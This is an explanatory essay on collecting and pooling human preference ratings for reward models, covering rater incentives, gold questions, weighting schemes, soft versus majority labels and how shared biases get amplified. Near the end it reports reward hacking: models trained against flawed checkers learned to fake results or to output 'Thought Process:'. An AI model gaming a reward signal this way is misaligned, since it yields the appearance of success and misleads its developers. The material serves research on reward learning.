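A developer can check some of the raters' work and pay according to the results, instead of comparing raters with their peers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who considers a share η of comparisons carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. The paper compares two ways of estimating η: asking an expert to judge the same comparisons, and asking the rater to judge some of them twice.

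Expert checks reveal little when people legitimately disagree. If a careful rater and an expert each prefer A with probability 0.7 on every comparison, they agree 58% of the time. If the rater is careful on only 80% of comparisons, agreement drops to 56.4%, a difference that would take thousands of checks to detect reliably. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal expert would have to check between 100 and 500 comparisons per rater.

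Repeated comparisons don't have this problem, because they measure raters against their own preferences. If careful raters repeat their choice 95% of the time, the same fall in effort lowers that rate to 86%. Repetition works well against the coin-tossers in the model, but a rater trying to avoid work would do better to adopt a simple rule. For example, a rater can be perfectly consistent without reading either output by always choosing the longer one.

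The form of the payment matters too. Many developers would pay a fixed bonus to everyone who passes a test. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, show why a longer test improves this scheme only slowly. Suppose the bonus requires 80 right answers out of 100 gold questions. A rater who could get 95% right by working hard can relax to 88% and still fail less than 1% of the time. With 1,000 questions and the same pass mark, they can relax to about 83%, because a more precise test lets them safely move closer to it.

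A developer can avoid this by making pay rise steadily with the score, so that every extra right answer earns something. The loss relative to observing effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a pass-or-fail bonus and 1/n under steadily rising pay, where n is the number of checked items. Quadrupling the number of checked items therefore cuts the loss to a quarter under steadily rising pay, but only to a little less than half under a pass-or-fail bonus. Liu, Wang and colleagues also proved that no contract can make the loss shrink faster than 1/n.

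Gold questions can motivate raters only if raters can't tell them from the other items. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend questions that have clear answers and look like the ordinary work, and suggest using a few tens to a hundred, since raters can exploit a small set. They chose comparisons for which a reward model's predictions were most certain, and tested them on 90 people from the recruitment platform Prolific. These comparisons were better attention checks than items with an instruction such as "Please select the first option". They produced a larger gap in accuracy on other items between people who answered every check correctly and people who missed at least one.

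That shows that disguised questions are better at identifying careful raters, but not that they made anyone more careful, though Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest they did. Choosing the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident also brings back the earlier problem with easy gold questions, because a rater could work honestly on obvious items and guess on difficult ones. And if the model's most confident answers reflect a preference for length, the test will reward raters who share it.

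### Earning trust and spending it later

Competence weights give raters another reason to do well on gold questions, because better scores bring more influence. A rater who wants to promote a product could answer honestly until the weights are set, then vote for that product whenever it appears.

Suppose such a rater gets 20 out of 20 gold questions right. With Li's smoothing, their weight is log(21/1) = 3.04. Three other raters, each with a competence of 0.7, have a combined weight of 2.54, so the first rater decides every comparison. If the developer never updates the weights, this rater can promote the product without losing any weight.

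Continued testing helps, but a long record can protect a dishonest rater. If the rater gets a 21st gold question wrong, their weight falls to log(21/2) = 2.35, and the other three can overrule them by agreeing. But after 200 right answers, it would take 15 wrong ones to bring the weight below 2.54. Counting only the last 20 or 30 gold questions would make the weight respond faster but the estimate noisier. Neither way of counting helps if no gold question mentions the product.

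Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, model self-interested raters who report preferences over many rounds and may misreport them to pull the pooled result toward their own preferences. A plain average weights all raters equally, however accurate they are, so its total loss compared with following the best rater grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Hao and Duan instead adjust the weights after each round in a way that makes honest reporting best for the raters and limits this loss to the order of √T, so the average loss per round tends to zero.

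Such an adjustment can reward honesty if it uses a proper scoring rule. Suppose a rater thinks A has a 70% chance of being better, and loses future weight in proportion to (report − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if A is better and 0 if it isn't. The expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report of 0.7 and 0.30 for an exaggerated report of 1. Raters who value their future weight should therefore report what they believe. But the developer has to find out whether A was better, which is easier for computer code than for a poem.

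*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) extends this approach to workers who want long-term influence or pay. It also covers the more realistic case where the developer can collect only limited feedback. Its mechanism chooses partly at random whom to ask, which keeps reports honest and the total loss on the order of √T.

Kleine Buening and colleagues object that Hao and Duan assume raters care about the pooled estimate of preferences, whereas real raters would care about how the trained system behaves. A rater who cares more about one result than about all later ones can also accept the penalty of losing future weight, and a rater who is about to leave has no future weight to lose.

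Capping the weights limits such a rater's influence. If no weight could exceed 2.20, the log-odds weight for a competence of 0.9, the three raters in the example could overrule the fourth whenever they agreed. If the fourth rater were honest and had a competence of 0.95, the cap would lower the panel's accuracy only from 0.950 to 0.942.

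## From pooled votes to a trained reward model

The voting rules described so far combine several judgments of the same comparison. Most preference datasets have only one judgment per comparison, so developers pool them by fitting a single set of scores to everyone's ratings.

### How the Bradley–Terry model weights raters

Suppose output A is better than output B by a true score gap of Δ. In the version of the Bradley–Terry model with a reliability β for each rater, rater i prefers A with probability pᵢ = σ(βᵢΔ), which is the rater's competence on this comparison. The logistic function σ is the inverse of the log odds, so the rater's log-odds weight is

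log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = βᵢΔ.

Since Δ is the same for every rater, it cancels from the ratio of any two weights. A rater with β = 2 should get 2.5 times the weight of one with β = 0.8 on every comparison. Their competences fall from 0.88 and 0.69 at a gap of 1 to 0.60 and 0.54 at a gap of 0.2, but the ratio of their weights stays at 2.5. The developer can therefore use β as a fixed weight without knowing how hard each comparison is. In the CrowdBT model, by contrast, the right ratio of weights for raters with η = 0.9 and η = 0.6 rises from 4 on the closest comparisons to 5.4 on the most obvious ones.

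Fitting the scores applies these weights automatically. Take one comparison with several ratings, and let yᵢ be 1 if rater i chose A and 0 otherwise. If the developer knows each β, the slope of the log-likelihood at a fitted gap g is

Σ βᵢ(yᵢ − σ(βᵢg)).

At g = 0 every σ is one half, so the slope is half the difference between the total β of A's supporters and that of B's. Because the log-likelihood has a single peak, the best-fitting gap favours A exactly when A's supporters have the larger total. This is the weighted majority rule with log-odds weights. When raters judge different comparisons, the sum includes all of them, and a rating of one pair also changes the scores of similar pairs.

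### One reliability for everyone

The standard reward model gives every rater the same β. When a comparison has several ratings, the fitted model therefore gives a higher reward to the output with more votes, as simple majority does.

A common β also distorts the size of the gaps. Pooled ratings give only the average of the raters' choice probabilities, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls the pooled win probability, and an average of different logistic curves is not a logistic curve. Suppose half the raters have β = 2 and half have β = 0.5. At a true gap of 0.5, the two groups choose the better output 73% and 56% of the time. The average is 65%, which gives a fitted gap of 0.60. At a true gap of 4, the average is 94% and the fitted gap is 2.75. An eightfold increase in the true gap therefore increases the fitted gap only 4.6-fold. If the weaker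 half guessed at random, the average could never exceed 75%, and no fitted gap could exceed log 3, or 1.10.

If each rater judges a random share of the comparisons, the outputs should still come out in the right order, because even the weaker raters tend to prefer the better one. The sizes of the gaps matter too, though. Under the training objective with a KL penalty, the best possible system gives each output a probability proportional to

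(its starting probability) × exp(score/τ).

A gap of g therefore multiplies the odds between two outputs by exp(g/τ). Suppose careful raters with β = 2 judge all the coding comparisons and careless ones with β = 0.5 judge all the medical ones. With τ = 0.5, a true gap of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the better output by 55 for code but only by 2.7 for medicine. The trained system would improve much less at medicine than at code simply because the medical raters were careless.

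### Three votes on one comparison, or one vote on three

If raters are right 70% of the time and err independently, a developer can buy three votes on one comparison and get a majority label that has a 78.4% chance of being right. The same money would buy one vote on each of three comparisons, giving three labels that each have a 70% chance.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, studied whether to label each test item with one vote or a majority of several when the test set is used to compare two classifiers, which could be two reward models. If a label is right with probability q, the better classifier's expected lead on the test set is proportional to 2q − 1. Taking a majority of three multiplies that lead by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is 1.42 at q = 0.7 and never more than 1.5. But with a fixed number of votes, it leaves a third as many items, which reduces precision by a factor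 of √3, or 1.73. This loss is larger than the gain, so single votes are better. With 600 votes, 70% accurate labels, and classifiers that are right 80% and 70% of the time with independent errors, a normal approximation gives about a 94% chance of identifying the better classifier with single votes and 90% with majorities of three.

Dorner and Hardt proved that one vote per item is best for any sufficiently large budget, and a search of nearly five billion smaller cases found no exception. They suggest that a cleverer scheme, such as asking a third rater only when the first two disagree, might be more competitive. At q = 0.7 that scheme needs 2.42 votes per item on average, and √2.42 is 1.56, so by the same rough test it is still worse than one vote per item.

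The result assumes that new items cost nothing. If preparing a comparison costs about as much as a vote, then at q = 0.7 three votes per comparison do as well as one. The theorem can also fail if label errors favour the worse classifier. For instance, if raters tend to prefer long answers and one reward model also scores them higher, single votes may rank that model first even though it is worse. Majority votes help only if most raters are right even on the comparisons where length misleads some of them.

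Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analysed training on votes from raters who vote independently and all follow the same underlying linear score. If the developer keeps every vote and the model describes the raters correctly, n items with m votes each give an error proportional to 1/√(nm). In a large dataset, three votes on each of 1,000 comparisons then give about the same error as one vote on each of 3,000. If the developer keeps only the majority label, repeated votes are less useful than votes on new items, because the variance of the fit falls in proportion to 1/√m instead of 1/m.

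Dorner and Hardt review mixed experimental evidence on training. Collecting repeated labels for the same items worked better for some decision trees when the labels were very noisy, but labeling new items worked better for fine-tuning language models with realistic noise.

When better labels cost more, the best choice of labels depends on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared labels costing $1 with weaker ones costing 10 cents on five classification tasks. Buying only weak labels was best with $64 or less, a mixture was best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only good labels was best above $1,024. The weak labels' errors are worth accepting only until the budget can buy enough good labels to train on.

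*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) gives similar advice for raters who pick the best of N outputs instead of the better of two. It recommends a larger N when human labels are scarce, and a smaller N with more comparisons when AI judges make labels cheap. However, it understates the work of finding the best of eight outputs in pairwise rounds, which takes seven comparisons over three rounds, not three comparisons.

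Adding more preference pairs may improve a reward model very little. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial set produced almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs improved performance steadily. Perhaps many of the errors in the uncurated pairs did not average out, but those pairs may also have repeated what the model had already learned.

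### Majority labels and soft labels

A majority label is the same for a 6–5 vote as for an 11–0 vote, whereas a soft label keeps the share of votes, which is about 0.55 for the 6–5 vote. Training on that share gives the same fit as training on each vote separately if each comparison is weighted by its number of votes.

Majority labels exaggerate the score gaps. If 70% of raters prefer A, the correct gap is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The majority of three independent raters prefers A 78.4% of the time, so a model trained on majority labels learns a gap of 1.29, or 2.47 with 11 raters. Cheng and colleagues show that this inflation grows roughly in proportion to √m. A developer could compensate with a larger τ if every comparison had the same number of votes, but no single τ corrects the gaps when some comparisons have three votes and others have eleven.

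They also found a good reason to use majority labels. When raters differ in reliability or the model is otherwise wrong, the fitted curve cannot match all the vote shares. The resulting error depends on which items happen to be in the dataset, and more votes on those items do not reduce it. A majority label depends only on which output most raters prefer, which is the same for all raters who are better than chance. Extra votes therefore continue to improve majority labels, though slowly. In experiments on two real datasets and one partly simulated dataset, models trained on all the votes were nevertheless more accurate and better calibrated.

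Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that keeping votes separate is often better, even for questions of fact, where Coyne would accept a single verdict. Majority labels also do more damage when most raters make the same mistake. If only 30% of raters choose the better output, a reward model trained on soft labels learns a reward gap of 0.85 in favor of the worse output, while one trained on majority labels from 11 raters learns a gap of 2.47.

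### From a vote margin to a probability

How sure should a developer be of a label after seeing the votes? If errors are independent and each output was equally likely to be better, the earlier formula 1/(1 + e^(−S)) gives the answer for a lead of S in the weighted vote. When all raters have competence p, a lead of d votes makes S equal to d × log(p/(1 − p)), so the winner's probability of being better is

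1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ).

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) applies this formula to 14 advisers, each with a competence of 0.7. Before the vote, their majority has a 0.938 chance of being right if a coin toss settles ties. After an 8–6 split, the chance is 0.845, the same as after a 2–0 vote. For three raters at 0.7, a unanimous verdict has a 0.927 chance of being right, and a 2–1 verdict has a 0.7 chance, no better than a single rater.

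This probability differs from the soft label. If 100 independent raters with a competence of 0.6 split 60–40 in favour of A, the probability that A is better is 0.9997, but the chance that another rater would choose A is still about 0.6. The Bradley–Terry model predicts raters' choices, so the developer should train it on 0.6. Training on 0.9997 would raise the score gap from 0.41 to 8.1.

The formula also holds only if p is the same on every comparison, but in the Bradley–Terry model competence depends on the gap between the two options' scores. In another example from Sasahara and colleagues, advisers have a competence of 0.51 on half the items and 0.89 on the other half, so the average is still 0.7. An 8–6 split almost always comes from a hard item, so the majority is right with probability only 0.52.

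Shared errors make even large margins unreliable. The earlier panel of 11, for example, is right with probability 0.8 on ordinary comparisons but only 0.3 on the 10% that are misleading.

| Vote | Probability the majority is right, by the formula with p = 0.75 | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0.750 | 0.649 |
| 8–3 | 0.996 | 0.885 |
| 11–0 | above 0.9999 | 0.975 |

Sasahara and colleagues also simulated 14 correlated advisers, each with a competence of 0.7. When the hidden variables that determined their answers had a correlation of 0.5, all 14 advisers were wrong on about one item in 66, compared with about one in 20 million if their errors had been independent.

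### Why training removes some errors and amplifies others

If each rating flips at random with probability e, the share of raters who choose the better output moves towards one half but never crosses it, as long as e is below one half:

observed share = 1/2 + (1 − 2e) × (true share − 1/2).

The scores shrink, but the better output still scores higher. For close comparisons, the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many ratings to reach the same precision, which is 2.8 times as many at e = 0.2 and 25 times at e = 0.4.

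Collecting more ratings does not remove a bias that raters share. Suppose that, between two equally good outputs, raters choose the longer one 55% of the time. The reward model learns to score the longer output higher by log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, and more ratings only make its estimate of that gap more precise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same argument about biases that come from the conditions raters work under. The reward model is trained to predict ratings, and learning a consistent bias helps it do so.

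Optimisation then magnifies the bias. With τ = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds in favour of the longer output by 7.4, so a system that initially chose the two outputs equally often would choose the longer one 88% of the time. If a third output were longer again by the same amount, the odds of choosing it over the shortest would be 55 to 1. Halpern and colleagues warn that, for this reason, errors that look minor in the reward model can have large effects.

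Random errors also create accidental preferences, but these shrink as the dataset grows. If a feature has no effect on quality, raters could easily favour it by chance in 51.6% of 1,000 comparisons, and the same optimisation would turn this into odds of 1.9 to 1. With 100,000 comparisons, an equally likely imbalance would produce odds of only 1.07 to 1.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses the distinction to argue that raters' inconsistencies do not all average out at scale, because some depend systematically on the circumstances. It also mentions the possible reply that such effects are too rare in real datasets to matter. The arithmetic cannot show whether this reply is correct, but it does show that a bias can matter without being large.

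### Experiments with random and systematic errors

Reward models can tolerate many random labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench when 25% of its training labels were replaced with random ones, 0.757 at 50%, 0.722 at 75% and 0.532, close to chance, at 100%. The same paper reports almost no harm from "systematic shift" noise, but this noise changed how raters used the rating scale without changing which output they preferred, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of shared errors.

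*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* compared a random rater with a reversed one, who tends to prefer the worse option. Four simulated raters, three of them reliable, judged separate pairs of robot behaviours. When the fourth answered at random, every training method learned. When the fourth was reversed, a method that weighted all raters equally almost never succeeded at sweeping an object into place with a robot arm. A method that learned a positive or negative β for each rater succeeded about 85% of the time. On a running task, it scored about 800, while no alternative exceeded 570.

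These results are less clear evidence about systematic error than they seem. A reversed rater gives about twice as many wrong answers as a random one. If pairs go to raters at random and the training method ignores who rated what, having one reversed rater out of four is equivalent to flipping 25% of the ratings at random. The equal-weight method therefore failed because of errors that would average out with enough data. The experiment does show how useful it is to know who gave each rating.

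The same method fails when most raters share the error. It learned the right direction in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one reversed, but in none of the runs with one reliable rater and three reversed. On a walking task with two reliable raters and three random ones, the method scored only 263 after 500 comparisons but performed well after 3,000 to 5,000. More comparisons did not bring the same improvement when most raters were reversed.

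The best-controlled evidence on how errors affect optimisation comes from systems trained against an automatic checker instead of a reward model. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic problems and added errors to a perfect checker. Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format did the same, because the model learned to avoid that format.

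The results were much worse when the checker accepted wrong answers with a recognisable feature. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker. It levelled off at 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python", because the model had learned to write code followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse can occur even if the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start, so a low error rate before training is little reassurance.

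An error shared across ratings does the most harm when a model can predict it from features of the output, such as its length or a favourite phrase. In another result from the review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and one model still reached 72.02% accuracy, compared with 75.85% without errors. All the answers to an affected question had the same error, but the affected questions had nothing in common that the model could exploit. By contrast, in one case that Gupta and Joshi describe, an AI judge tended to accept answers that opened like a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the trained system's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

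Tolerance of random errors also has limits. A different model collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were reversed. In another study, reversing the rewards for 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 percentage points.

### Choosing whom to ask

When the gap is near zero, the information in one answer is proportional to β², so the developer should ask the most reliable rater. For any gap Δ, the information is

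β² × σ(βΔ) × (1 − σ(βΔ)).

On clear comparisons, a less reliable rater can therefore be more informative. At a gap of 3, a rater with β = 1 provides 0.045 units of information, while one with β = 2 provides only 0.010. The more reliable rater almost always gives the same answer, which shows that A is better but very little about how much better. For a given gap, information is greatest when βΔ is about 2.4, where the rater is right 92% of the time. If the developer only needs to know which output is better, the more reliable rater is always more informative.

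*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) chooses a rater at each step so that the reward model approaches the correct one as efficiently as possible. It assumes that every β is known and that the comparisons arrive at random. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) instead estimates β and accounts for each rater's price. It uses vaccine testing as its case study.

Liu and colleagues note that many of these methods assume a rater is equally reliable in every context. Such a method could keep sending medical questions to an excellent programmer. If raters share a bias and the developer estimates β from their ratings, a rater who resists the bias will get a lower β for disagreeing with the others. The developer will then ask that rater less often, unless comparisons with independently checked answers reveal the mistake.
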